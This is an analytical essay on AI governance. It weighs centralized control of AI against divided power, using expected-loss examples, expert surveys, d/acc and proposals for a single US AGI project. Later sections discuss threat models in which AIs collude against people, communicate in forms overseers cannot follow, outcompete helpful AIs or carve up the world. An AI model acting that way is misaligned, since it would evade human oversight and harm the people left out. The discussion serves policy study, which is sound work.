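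Governments face similar pressure from foreign competitors. A state that lets AI run its administration and defence may outperform one that waits for human officials. The state using AI then needs fewer of its citizens as taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and has less reason to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army without taxing the public. Elections might continue, with politicians relying on AI to draft and explain the laws.

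Voters could try to prevent this while they still have influence, for example by taxing AI profits and sharing out the money. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies would use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion, which would make them wealthier still. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

The argument is mostly theoretical, and the comparison with oil states has a counterexample in Norway, which was an established democracy when it discovered oil in 1969 and has remained one. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that accounts of gradual disempowerment depend on uninterrupted technological progress. That assumption may not hold, because mass unemployment could provoke strikes, sabotage or elections that interrupt progress.

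If Kulveit and colleagues are right, dividing AI among many companies does not protect people, because competition among those companies displaces them. A central authority would not necessarily protect them either. It could forbid companies to replace people, but once it could run itself with AI, it would need its citizens no more than any other government that could do the same.

### How close the competitors are

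The evidence so far shows no single winner emerging. Raschka found that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models in December 2026, which is typical of the past two years. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it was released in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release in 2025. For the 2026 releases, the lag was 95 days for Kimi K3, 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 175 for Amazon's Ergo. These figures show no steady widening. Part of the three-month gap is the time since Moonshot released its model, because the gap grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model.

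Using its own capability index, the research group Epoch AI found that open-weight models have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap is wider in cybersecurity, an important area for a company or state that might want to sabotage its rivals. Barry reported in October, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. But a model that is half a year behind can still do serious damage. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

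The closed-model companies are also close to one another. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch AI's index, and that Google was closer to them than at any time since February. On Artificial Analysis's index, according to Willison, the best models from Anthropic, Moonshot, OpenAI and Google scored 58, 55, 53 and 53. By 11 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's index, eight points above Google's Gemini 4 Argon. That equals the average gap between the best open and closed models, so a company that is level with its rivals one month can be some months behind them the next.

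This is good evidence that economies of scale have not produced a monopoly. It is weaker evidence about an intelligence explosion, because competitors in one could stay close until shortly before one of them pulled away.

### What the gaps leave out

Public scores cover only models that companies have released. If a company kept its best AI for its own research, outsiders would see a close contest while its lead grew. A company is most likely to withhold a model this way when a lead matters most.

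The scores also don't measure how many copies of a model someone can run. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but running a million copies as researchers, hackers or soldiers takes an enormous number of chips. If two companies have equally good AI and one has 50 times as much computing power, it can run about 50 times as many copies. The uneven distribution of chips between the United States and China could therefore matter even if the gap between their models closed.

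Competition between AI companies does not show who controls each one. Fortune reported in October 2026, in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, that Anthropic's plan for selling shares to the public gave its seven founders 50.1 per cent of the vote on most matters through a single share. The founders do not control everything, because a separate trust elects a majority of the board. They also lose the special vote if fewer than three of them remain in their holding company for 90 days. Dario Amodei, one of the seven, has said that AI tends to concentrate power. A competitor three months behind limits what Anthropic can charge, but it does not enable the other shareholders to outvote the founders.

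## Weighing catastrophe against tyranny

Divided power and central control each carry a risk of both catastrophe and tyranny. Divided power can end in tyranny if one competitor wins or if people slowly lose their influence, and central control can end in extinction if the authority builds an AI it cannot control. Choosing between them therefore means comparing two mixtures of risk. A short calculation with invented figures shows what the comparison depends on.

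### The break-even point

Let the loss from human extinction be 1 and the loss from permanent tyranny be L. L is 0.5 for someone who thinks tyranny is half as bad as extinction, and 2 for someone who thinks it is twice as bad.

| | Risk of extinction | Risk of permanent tyranny | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Divided power** | 10% | 2% | 0.10 + 0.02L |
| **Central control** | 3% | 12% | 0.03 + 0.12L |

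Central control lowers the risk of extinction by 7 percentage points and raises the risk of tyranny by 10. If L is the loss from tyranny relative to the loss from extinction, central control is the worse choice when 0.10L exceeds 0.07, which happens when L is above 0.7. At an L of 0.5, the expected loss is 0.09 under central control and 0.11 under divided power. At an L of 1, it is 0.15 under central control and 0.12 under divided power.

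Changing a single probability can move the break-even point a long way.

| Change to the example | Central control is worse if L is above |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7 |
| Competition carries an 8% risk of tyranny, not 2% | 1.75 |
| Central control lowers the risk of extinction only to 8%, not 3% | 0.2 |
| Competition carries a 12% risk of tyranny, not 2% | No value of L |

If competition carries an 8 per cent risk of tyranny, only someone who thinks tyranny is much worse than extinction should reject central control. Two people who agree on how bad tyranny would be can therefore still disagree about central control if only one of them expects competition to keep power divided.

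They may also disagree about L. Thiel wants people to worry more about a world state than about Armageddon, perhaps because his L is high or perhaps just because he thinks a world state is more likely. For anyone who regrets extinction mainly because it prevents billions of future lives, L depends on what life under the tyranny would be like. L is below 1 if most of those lives would be worth living, and can be far above 1 if they would be miserable.

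*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) describes the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns's view that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering it could cause, not because it would prevent people from being born. On her view, a tyranny that tormented many generations could easily be worse than a quick extinction. Bostrom, by contrast, counts any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe. His definition includes even a fair and peaceful society that lasts for a billion years without major technological progress. Cremer and Kemp suspect that many people would refuse to class such a society with extinction in a nuclear war.

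### How little anyone knows about the probabilities

Nobody has measured any of the four percentages in the example. Cremer and Kemp warn that calculations of expected loss are least reliable when probabilities are low and evidence is thin, and that numbers can make a personal judgement look like science. They mention the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe within a century, which journalists have repeatedly mistaken for the chance of extinction. Ord's figure also includes permanent dystopia, so it combines the two outcomes that people need to separate when making this choice. Beard (2020) reviewed the methods behind such estimates and found that people often relied on poor applications of those methods when better applications existed.

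Central control might also prevent fewer catastrophes than its designers expect. Cremer and Kemp describe a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments respond to disaster by using emergency powers to reassert their authority. They cite a study that found more deaths from natural disasters where the executive used more emergency provisions, after allowing for the size and severity of the disaster. The powers may not have caused the deaths, since governments that rely on them may be badly prepared in other ways. But the finding is a reason to doubt that an authority with sweeping powers would reduce the risk of extinction to 3 per cent.

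*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that asked experts to put numbers on the risk of concentrated power. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. The experts rated the severity only of risks they claimed to know about. Eighty claimed expertise in "power centralization" and 68 in "competitive dynamics".

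For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to 2030. They did this once assuming no additional measures against AI risks, and once assuming pragmatic, cost-effective ones. The table lists the five risks, out of 24, they rated most severe.

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | Chance with pragmatic measures |
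|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, 23.5 per cent included power centralization. Only weapons and cyberattacks ranked higher, at 26.8 per cent.

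The panel rated competition and concentrated power as about equally dangerous. The 95 per cent intervals for the chance of catastrophe largely overlap, at 12.0 to 21.6 per cent for competition and 12.1 to 24.8 per cent for power centralization. However, the experts expected ordinary measures to help more against competition. One of them called power centralization perhaps the hardest risk to reduce, because the organizations that develop AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits.

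These percentages cannot replace the invented ones. The study's definition of power centralization includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and its catastrophic level begins at more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. That level also includes "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in", although Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that lock-in might belong at the level of more than 100 million deaths. The 18 per cent is therefore not a forecast of permanent tyranny. Saeri and colleagues also note that power centralization has no historical base rate, that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that specialists often rate extreme outcomes as more probable than the best forecasters do. They did not ask whether a central authority would make things better or worse.

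### Whether people could undo the result

Unlike extinction, a tyranny might end. Suppose that half of all tyrannies are permanent, with an L of 1, and that the other half end soon enough to have an L of only 0.1. The average L is then 0.55, which is below the original break-even point of 0.7, so central control is the better choice even if permanent tyranny is as bad as extinction.

This adjustment assumes that tyrannies are equally durable under both arrangements, but by Caplan's argument about free neighbours, those that grow out of competition may be less durable. If every tyranny that grew out of central control were permanent, and only half of those that grew out of competition were, central control would have an expected loss of 0.15 and divided power about 0.11. A competitor that had defeated all its rivals would leave no free neighbours either, so the advantage of divided power depends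 on how often its tyrannies arise that way.

If divided power goes badly, countries can usually still create a central authority, but a central authority that goes badly may refuse to dissolve itself. This is a reason to wait before centralizing, though waiting also carries risk. If five more years of divided power carry a 2 per cent risk of extinction, what people learn in those years has to be worth that risk. Some dangers may also become impossible to control in the meantime, since nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released.

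### Between the two extremes

The example offers only two choices, but a third could be an inspectorate that can only halt dangerous training runs. Suppose it carries a 5 per cent risk of extinction and a 4 per cent risk of tyranny. Its expected loss is then 0.05 + 0.04L, which is lower than that of central control when L is above 0.25 and lower than that of divided power when L is below 2.5. People with very different views of tyranny could therefore all prefer it.

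A limited body would still be the best choice for any L between 0.25 and 1.5 even if it had a 20 per cent chance of growing into full central control, with the risks that brings. Sceptics will argue that such a body would not stay limited. The possibility that it would grow and lead to tyranny weakens the case for it, but does not defeat that case unless such growth is very likely or the limited body does little to prevent extinction.

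Cremer and Kemp similarly object that Bostrom's vulnerable world argument leaves humanity to choose between universal surveillance and giving up technological progress altogether. They would consider banning or delaying particular technologies, and cite the 1976 convention against hostile weather modification, which seems to have curtailed research. The precedent is encouraging but weak, because states never stood to gain as much from controlling the weather as they do from advanced AI.

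*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, also allows the same arrangement to lead to different outcomes. Its five scenarios vary in how fast AI improves and whether one dominant actor or many competitors develop it, and each scenario has two endings.

In *Plateau*, AI progress slows and many groups run their own models. In one ending, people have wide access to AI and time to adapt. In the other, a research collective strips the safeguards from a powerful open-weight model, and automated attacks overwhelm small companies and local governments. The United States, the European Union and China then ban the open publication of large models, so dispersed development leads to demand for control. In *Big AI*, a few American companies dominate. Europe does well when it has its own competitive developer and customers can switch to open models. When Europe lacks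 those alternatives, the American companies suspend services after the European Union refuses to weaken its rules.

*Diplomacy* comes closest to the inspectorate. In its better ending, a treaty limits how capable AI may be, and an international agency audits the licensed companies. The member states review the limit each year and can raise it by a large majority. Growth is rapid, although many people worry about the power of the few licensed companies. In the worse ending, there is no such treaty, and an agreement between the United States and China erodes. Good institutions explain only part of the difference, because researchers also learn to detect deception by AI in the better ending and lose the ability to follow its reasoning in the worse one.

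The scenarios are stories, and their authors chose to split them evenly between better and worse endings, so they are not evidence of how likely each ending is. In *Plateau*, progress levels off by late 2026, which did not happen. The scenarios are useful for identifying conditions that the calculation leaves out, such as whether customers can leave a dominant supplier. The Centre for Future Generations itself warns that AI may centralize power on an unprecedented scale, and says open-weight models help prevent this but require strong defences against misuse.

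### Who may choose for everyone

Even if we knew the probabilities exactly, we would still have to settle L, which is a judgement about what matters. Cremer and Kemp, who worked at extinction-risk research centres in Oxford and Cambridge, argue that a small group of experts should not make that judgement for everyone else. They say three beliefs have dominated their field: that people should use technology to move beyond human biology, that the best future contains the greatest total well-being, and that effects on the distant future can outweigh the needs of people alive today. They think few people hold all three. In one survey they cite, under a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes the second belief.

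Cremer and Kemp consider Bostrom's paper on vulnerable worlds an example of the problem. Bostrom published the idea of universal surveillance in a policy journal with a list of policy implications and presented it in a TED talk with more than 2.5 million views, though he did not say that the world should adopt it. Some people would accept the risk of an authoritarian state taking over such a system, while others would be appalled. Cremer and Kemp want citizens' assemblies to deliberate on proposals like this, and ordinary citizens to approve them before they take effect.

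Cremer and Kemp give three reasons for democratic decision-making. The future of humanity is a common project, so anyone who wants to exclude some people's views needs a compelling argument. Diverse groups can solve problems better than more uniform groups of more able people, according to work by the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page. Voters, who would bear the consequences of extreme measures, can stop them. Cremer and Kemp point out that even imperfect democracies prevent famines and make war less likely.

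Hong and Page's result supports wide consultation about probabilities more than about L, because their model assumes that people share a goal and differ only in how they search for solutions. People who assign different values to L have different goals.

A vote would not remove that difficulty. Suppose 60 of 100 citizens set L at 0.5 and 40 set it at 3. With the original probabilities, a majority votes for central control. But the average L is 1.5, well above the break-even point, so a procedure that weighed how strongly people feel would reject it. Cremer and Kemp call for people to deliberate and then combine their preferences by some method, such as majority voting, but the choice of method can decide the outcome.

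Cremer announced the paper in a forum post, also called *Democratising Risk*, which drew a long debate. She wrote that some senior scholars had tried to stop its publication because they feared offending the donors who fund the field. Several funders replied that they welcomed such criticism. One reader, Rubi, objected that the paper ignored how hard it is to include future generations in a democratic process. Most of the people who would live under a permanent tyranny, or never be born because of an extinction, cannot vote. Cremer answered other criticisms by saying the paper was meant to identify open questions, but Rubi complained that she had not addressed this one. The objection also applies to rule by experts, who cannot consult future generations either. Another reader thought direct democracy was a very bad way to run anything that has to get things done.

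Leaving the matter to existing institutions is also a choice about who decides. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI technologists now set the levels of acceptable risk without democratic deliberation. It draws on the risk analyst Chauncey Starr, who observed that autocracies and armed forces judge risks by what preserves the regime, while democracies also consider what individuals would accept. A government that judged risks by what preserves the regime might give a low L to a tyranny it expected to run.

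A national vote would be fairer to that country's citizens but would still impose their choice on foreigners, who would share the risk of extinction and might live under the resulting authority. A binding global vote would avoid this, but it would need a body able to enforce the result on states that lost, and the vote would be about whether to create such a body. Advisory assemblies could begin without one, but governments and companies could ignore them.

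## The case for keeping many centres of power

Pluralists would rather nobody made this choice for everyone. If power over AI stays divided among many independent holders, societies can take different risks and change their minds later. But that freedom is worth little to a society if a neighbour's mistake can kill everyone in it, so the case for pluralism depends on how dangerous the technology is as well as on politics.

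### What pluralists want

Pluralism differs from free-market competition because a market can end with one winner. A pluralist would then want a government to break up the winner or pay for an alternative. Pluralism also doesn't require equal power. Suppose four countries have 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of the world's military strength. The strongest could defeat any one of the others but not all three together, which may be enough to restrain it. Pluralists can also accept strict rules, as long as somebody can overrule or replace the people who enforce them.

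Having many holders of power does not make them independent. If ten companies build their products on the same AI model, a hidden flaw in it could affect all ten at once, and whoever controls the model could shut them all down.

### Four arguments for dividing power

One argument is that nobody knows for certain which values are right, and people often discover moral mistakes by comparing their way of life with others. An authority that imposed one set of values on the whole world would remove that comparison. John Stuart Mill made a similar argument in *On Liberty* (1859), calling for different "experiments of living". But divided power also protects people who are wrong. In the nineteenth century, Britain used its naval supremacy to suppress the Atlantic slave trade against the wishes of states that profited from it. Pluralists can reply that a world government in 1750 would almost certainly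 have allowed slavery, and that abolitionists could win in one country before they had persuaded the rest.

James Madison defended the American constitution by arguing that rival centres of power would check one another. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote in 1788. This argument assumes that people with power will sometimes abuse it, that their rivals can find out and resist, and that the rivals gain more by resisting than by joining in. The last assumption is the weakest, since competitors often form cartels.

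AI itself might provide some of the checks on power. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes the constitution in which Anthropic instructs its model Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. But Anthropic trains Claude and can rewrite the document, so outsiders still need some power over the company.

People also need somewhere else to go. East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961 to stop losing workers, after roughly three million people had left for the West. The possibility of leaving restrains a ruler only if people can afford to go, another country will admit them, and the ruler loses something when they leave. AI could undermine the last condition. A government that no longer needed workers might be glad to see its critics leave, and although those critics would escape, their leaving would do little to help the people who stayed.

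The fourth argument is that groups with different values can gain by trade. Suppose two groups each hold 50 units of land and 50 of computing power. The first values a unit of land at 3 points and a unit of computing power at 1, and the second does the reverse. Each starts with 200 points. If the first trades all its computing power for all the second's land, each has 300. A war that destroyed half of everything and gave the rest to the winner would be worth only 100 points to each on average, if their chances were even. But a group that could seize everything without a fight would get 400, so trade is the better choice only while neither side can be sure of an easy victory.

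*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a post from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds research on emerging technologies, argues that AI could greatly increase the gains from cooperation. Groups would then accept more deals that left them better off, even if a rival gained more. The argument is weaker for people who think a neighbour's way of life is an atrocity, since they would rather stop it than gain from cooperating. The gains from cooperation could also shrink if AI let each group produce everything it needed at home.

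### Making defence easier than attack

All four arguments fail if any holder of power can easily destroy the others. A proposal called d/acc is meant to prevent this by changing which technologies people build. Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, described the idea in an essay that Fortune covered (Roberts, 2023). *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) gives the full name as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". "Differential" means speeding up some technologies more than others. Buterin wants faster progress on those that protect people, such as vaccines and secure software, and wants them to work without a central authority.

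Buterin argues that free political systems do best when defence is easy. When attack is easy, he expects a war of all against all until the strongest takes over. Hobbes had much the same fear, but Buterin wants to remove its cause instead of appointing a sovereign.

Buterin thinks every part of the name is necessary. Spreading technology widely while neglecting defence leaves everyone exposed, and eventually someone may offer protection and stay in charge permanently. But if a central authority controls the defences, it may itself become the source of danger. He gives the example of Covid, which may have come from research that several governments funded. The World Health Organization then took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. He argues that slowing technology in general does a lot of harm and rewards whoever cheats most, although he accepts that efforts to stop the spread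 of nuclear weapons have succeeded so far.

Buterin illustrates the idea by imagining a new virus in 2042. Air filters already run in most buildings, pocket devices can detect the virus in a room, and laboratories will soon be able to make a vaccine from public instructions. About 60 per cent of people wear masks when their device warns them and stay at home if they test positive, and the outbreak dies out within two months.

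A hypothetical example shows how this could work. Suppose each infected person would normally infect 3 others, and filters halve that to 1.5. If 60 per cent of people follow the advice, and doing so makes them 60 per cent less likely to pass the virus on, the average falls to 0.96 and the outbreak shrinks without anyone forcing the other 40 per cent to comply. But someone designing a weapon would aim for a more contagious virus. If each infected person would normally infect 8 others, the same measures reduce the average only to about 2.6, and the outbreak keeps growing.

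Attack may stay cheaper than defence however much people spend on defence, but the balance probably differs between fields. An AI that finds flaws in software can help the software's developers fix them before attackers exploit them. A fix can reach millions of computers in a day, while vaccinating millions of people takes far longer.

A different problem, raised in *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc*, is that the plan relies on people approving of those who build the right technologies. This approval would have to outlast d/acc's current supporters, even though incentives often shape culture. Owocki (2026), a supporter, says in *The d/acc Ecosystem* that d/acc also lacks funding and a way to identify which projects really reduce harm. Buterin has worked on ways to fund projects that benefit everyone but earn no profit, and he admits that one of these methods, letting the public direct the money,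 tends to become a popularity contest.

The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They said defences might be ready in fifty years, but AGI could arrive in three and superintelligence three years later. His first answer is to place legal liability on users and on the companies that build or offer AI. He would even consider extending liability to the owners of equipment that an AI takes over, to give them a reason to secure it.

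If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all approved their use every week. The approval would cover every such chip or none, so no government could exempt its army. Buterin considers armies the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe and expects ordinary regulation to exempt them. However, any one of the three bodies could stop the world's large-scale AI by withholding its signature, so a plan meant to avoid central power would still create a great deal of it. He calls both liability and the chip controls temporary, because a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what takes a supercomputer now.

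### How many people should have access

The five-year estimate matters most for pandemic weapons, because a single group could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose every group with access to a certain AI has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of using it to start a pandemic. The yearly risk of a pandemic is then about 1 in 10,000 with ten such groups and about 63 per cent with 100,000. The vulnerable world hypothesis is most damaging to the case for pluralism here, because dividing power more widely increases the risk.

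Pluralists can reply that power can be divided without giving everyone access to everything. Ten independent laboratories can check each other, and people can leave one for another, even if none will help a customer design a virus. Pluralists disagree among themselves about whether this justifies restricting open-weight models. Governments could also control the materials, for example by requiring companies that make custom DNA to refuse orders for dangerous sequences.

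Accidents also happen under central control. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet Union, which had already joined a treaty banning biological weapons, blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

These replies are good reasons not to give one authority a monopoly on dangerous research, but they are weaker answers to the danger from a model that anyone can already download. If Buterin is right about how quickly computing becomes cheap, restricting access only delays the danger, so defences against engineered viruses have to be ready before the delay ends.

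### One AI or many

Some pluralists expect AI systems themselves to hold power. In a January 2026 essay, the AI researcher Beren Millidge contrasts "AI monotheism", in which one AI ends up controlling everything, with "AI polytheism", in which many AIs of roughly similar power coexist for a long time. With a single AI, its builders get one attempt at giving it good values. In a 2026 talk, *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, he said that success would mean "we basically create God" and that failure would kill everyone.

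With many AIs, people can learn from their mistakes. If the first AI is flawed, a better one will probably replace it soon. Millidge points out that safety researchers in 2015 could not have aligned GPT-4, or made it act as people intended, without first seeing models like it. After a few years of trial and error with earlier systems, developers had methods that worked reasonably well. He also argues that one badly behaved AI need not be a disaster. Human societies survive despite having criminals, and a society of AIs might too if attack were no easier than defence and enough of the other AIs behaved well.

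A reader of *Multipolar AI is Underrated* noted that having several AIs makes it more likely both that at least one is well aligned and that at least one is badly aligned. If five AIs each have an independent 80 per cent chance of being well aligned, at least one almost certainly will be. But there is also a 67 per cent chance that at least one will not be, compared with 20 per cent for a single AI. Having more AIs is therefore safer only if the well-aligned ones can contain the others.

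Even AIs that start out good might not stay that way. Millidge describes how competition could favour AIs that spend everything on their own growth over those that spend something on people. Suppose two groups of AIs start with equal resources. The ruthless group doubles its resources every year, while the helpful group gives some away and so grows its resources by only 90 per cent a year. After 50 years the helpful group has only about 7 per cent of the total. AIs' values might also drift as they learn from one another, and almost any random change would make the AIs care less about people.

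One possible reply is that the helpful AIs in the same example, despite losing most of their share, are vastly richer than when they began and could still support people well. Growth that fast also cannot continue for long. Once resources run out, a slow-growing AI can keep its share indefinitely if defence is easy, but if the ruthless AIs can easily take what the helpful ones have, competition becomes the kind in Alexander's harsher examples, where those who refuse to join in do not survive. Millidge calls his essay highly speculative, and nobody has observed selection among AIs over anything like this period.

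### Separating the powers of AI

Madison thought rivals needed rules to restrain each other, and *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) adapts his approach to AI. It treats some AI systems as a fourth holder of power, alongside the people, the state and private enterprises. An AI system qualifies if others have to treat its outputs as decisions and cannot easily bypass it. One example is a fraud-detection system that causes a bank to freeze a customer's account. Treating an AI system as a holder of power doesn't imply that it is conscious, any more than a company's legal status implies that the company has a mind.

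Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues want to divide some powers and centralize others.

| Divided powers | Central powers |
|---|---|
| Communities can refuse AI systems in their area | Independent bodies can demand evidence and penalize violations |
| Open-source, public and private developers compete | Those who deploy AI have a legal duty to the people it affects |
| An AI's authority to make decisions expires unless someone renews it | AI may not decide certain matters, such as criminal sentences or asylum claims |
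| People can override AI in high-stakes cases | The public has AI infrastructure that companies do not control |

Checks of this kind already work in some places. When Britain cancelled school exams in 2020, the government assigned grades with an algorithm that marked down many students from disadvantaged schools. Public protest forced the government to return to teachers' assessments.

The comparison with Madison is less convincing where AI is supposed to check people, states and companies. Madison expected officials to resist one another because each would want to protect the powers of his own office. *The Digital Gorilla* lists ways AI can affect the other three, but they are mostly harms, such as manipulating choices and acting too fast for regulators, and a system that manipulates voters does not protect them from the state. The useful checks in the proposal are those that other institutions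 impose on AI and on each other.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also accept that rapid advances may require temporary centralization. They would review such powers regularly and let them expire, which works only if someone is strong enough to insist on it. They warn that their system could turn into "governance theater", with many committees and few decisions. The system assumes a liberal democracy with a market economy, so it offers little guidance on restraining AI in China.

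### Rival AIs that cooperate against people

*Multipolar AI is Underrated* suggests giving people personal AIs that search for partners, negotiate deals and help ensure both sides keep them. It mentions research by Critch and others on programs that can read each other's code. In the game of the two developers, such a program could confirm that its rival would be careful before committing to be careful too. But AIs that could make reliable promises to one another on people's behalf could also agree to act against people, and separate AIs cannot check one another if they take the same side.

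Some AIs already interact with little human involvement. Jang's *Moltbook and the pluralist turn in AGI governance* describes a social network where only AI agents may post. More than a million registered within days, and some began drafting a constitution to govern themselves. They wrote it in public and in ordinary language, so people could read it. Millidge expects advanced AIs to exchange their internal states directly, at a speed and in a form that no person could follow.

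One argument is that AIs of unrelated design seem less likely to collude, so people could ask one to look for errors or deception in another's work. How well this works depends on how different the AIs are. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues cite research suggesting that language models may develop similar internal representations despite differences in design and training.

A stronger reply is to limit what each AI can do. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* uses seL4 as its model. seL4 is the core of an operating system, and it gives each component only the permissions its task requires, so an attacker who takes over one part gains little access to the rest. Vehicles using seL4 withstood hacking attempts in a test by DARPA, a US military research agency. Society could similarly rely on many specialized AIs, none with the access or general ability to seize power, so they would gain less by colluding.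 The post acknowledges, however, that developers are moving towards general-purpose agents, and a company that kept its AI narrow could lose customers to one that did not.

### A few rivals dividing the world

The holders of power could also agree among themselves and leave everyone else out. Russia, Prussia and Austria kept a rough balance in the late eighteenth century partly by dividing Poland between them, and by 1795 no Polish state was left. Millidge thinks powerful AIs might settle their rivalry by sharing out the universe according to their relative strength, since each would prefer this to endless conflict. In the example of land and computing power, both groups would be content with 300 points, and a third group with no army and nothing to sell would get none.

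A deal can benefit everyone who makes it and ruin those left out of it, which is a serious problem for the argument from trade. The most likely parties to such a deal today are the United States and China. Chatham House, a British research institute, says that both are firmly ahead in frontier AI and that people usually think other countries have little influence over the race. It also thinks the race may become more fragmented if present trends continue, with more countries developing competitive AI.

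Pluralists can answer that two blocs are still better than one, because people can compare them and may be able to move between them. This advantage is limited, since both blocs could close their borders and neither would have to treat its own people well to remain strong. Smaller countries are better protected if they have something larger countries need, such as the machines that make advanced chips, or if they can form an alliance large enough to affect the balance of power.

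### When divided power would be stable

Millidge's account of alliances suggests how a balance of power could last. In strategy games between human players, the leader rarely keeps growing until it wins, because the others see the danger and ally against it. He thinks the same happened in Europe from about the seventeenth century, when coalitions of states limited the growth of the strongest. This could work with AI only if the leader is weaker than its rivals combined and they have time to react.

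Rivals would have time to form a coalition against a leading developer if AI took longer to improve itself than they took to catch up. Millidge notes that training a new model now commonly takes three to six months, so a developer a few months ahead could complete only about one training cycle before the others reached its present level. He also expects diminishing returns, because each further improvement has needed a much larger increase in resources. If an AI could improve itself in hours, a coalition would form too late.

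Millidge observes that balance-of-power games often end in a stable but violent state, with two alliances of almost equal strength permanently at war. If the alliances had nuclear or biological weapons, that could be as bad as any tyranny. Dividing power therefore also requires defences good enough that neither side expects to gain by striking first. Until those defences exist, most people must not have access to the means of mass destruction.

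These conditions can conflict. Strong defences that stop a bad AI from taking over would also stop a good AI from removing its dangerous rivals. Millidge adds that if a single AI would probably be bad, even a developer that cannot win the race can help by staying close to the leader, because that leaves the leader less time to gain a decisive advantage. But a developer that hurries to stay close may skip safety tests on its own AI.

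How well the present world meets the conditions depends on whether one counts companies or countries. Several companies are within months of the leading one, and none appears able to dominate the rest. The balance between countries is much less even, because most of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States. By that measure, all other countries together would be weaker than the United States, so the balance depends heavily on American companies remaining independent of one another and of their government.

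## One AI project or several

Congress could end that independence by merging the leading American developers into one project or by closing all but one. Neither step would require a treaty, which makes this the most practical form of the dispute over centralized control.

### The commission's proposal

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) monitors how trade with China affects national security, according to its *2024 Executive Summary* (2024). In November 2024, it made 32 recommendations. The first called for a "Manhattan Project-like program", according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. The commission wanted multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a DX rating for the work, the highest priority in American defence contracting. It also recommended a check on the safety testing of consumer products from China, but did not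 recommend any safety testing of AI.

Despite its name, the programme could include several projects. The government could contract with five AI companies and leave them competing, as it does with aircraft makers. If it instead put the work under one command, as in the wartime Manhattan Project, it would have to decide what happens to four of the five companies.

### Racing at home and abroad

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares merging AI companies into one project with keeping them separate. The simplest argument for merging is that a developer with no domestic rival can take its time. Companies publish thresholds at which they would stop training a dangerous model, but they are reluctant to stop alone. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that Anthropic's policy at the time let it lower its safeguards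 if a less careful developer was overtaking it. A single project could set one threshold without the risk of a domestic rival overtaking it.

Forethought expects the gain to be smaller than it looks. Teams inside the project might still compete, and the government could regulate separate companies instead of merging them. Competition can also reward care. Companies look for faults in one another's systems and publish safety research to appear more responsible than their rivals. A safer product can also win customers if they can tell it is safer.

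The effect on the American lead over China is harder to predict. A merged project could pool all the American chips, extend the lead and then use the extra time for testing. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and a merger gains it another four. It could then pause for up to ten months before China drew level. But if China responded by merging its own developers and gained six months, the American lead would be four months, two less than before the merger.

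Forethought thinks China would probably speed up its AI development. Bureaucracy could also slow the American project, and China might try to obstruct it, for instance by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. Even a long lead might go unused, because a government that had merged its AI companies to beat China would find it politically awkward to pause for testing.

### Protecting the models from theft

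Anyone who steals a model's parameters gets the result of a very expensive training run almost free. A single project would have fewer security systems that can fail, and it could rely on government experts. Suppose each of four companies has a 10 per cent chance every year of having its best model stolen. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year is about 34 per cent. Merging the companies' projects would make theft less likely as long as the merged project's annual risk stayed below 34 per cent.

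Merging AI companies into a single project might not reduce the risk of model theft by much. The project would be a more valuable target, so foreign spies would probably attack it earlier and harder. It might also have more staff and buildings to secure than the four companies combined. If pooled chips let it reach a dangerous level of capability sooner, it would have less time to prepare its defences. Forethought therefore expects a merger to do more to keep models away from criminals and minor states than from China, which has the skill to attack a well-defended project and would have a stronger motive to do so.

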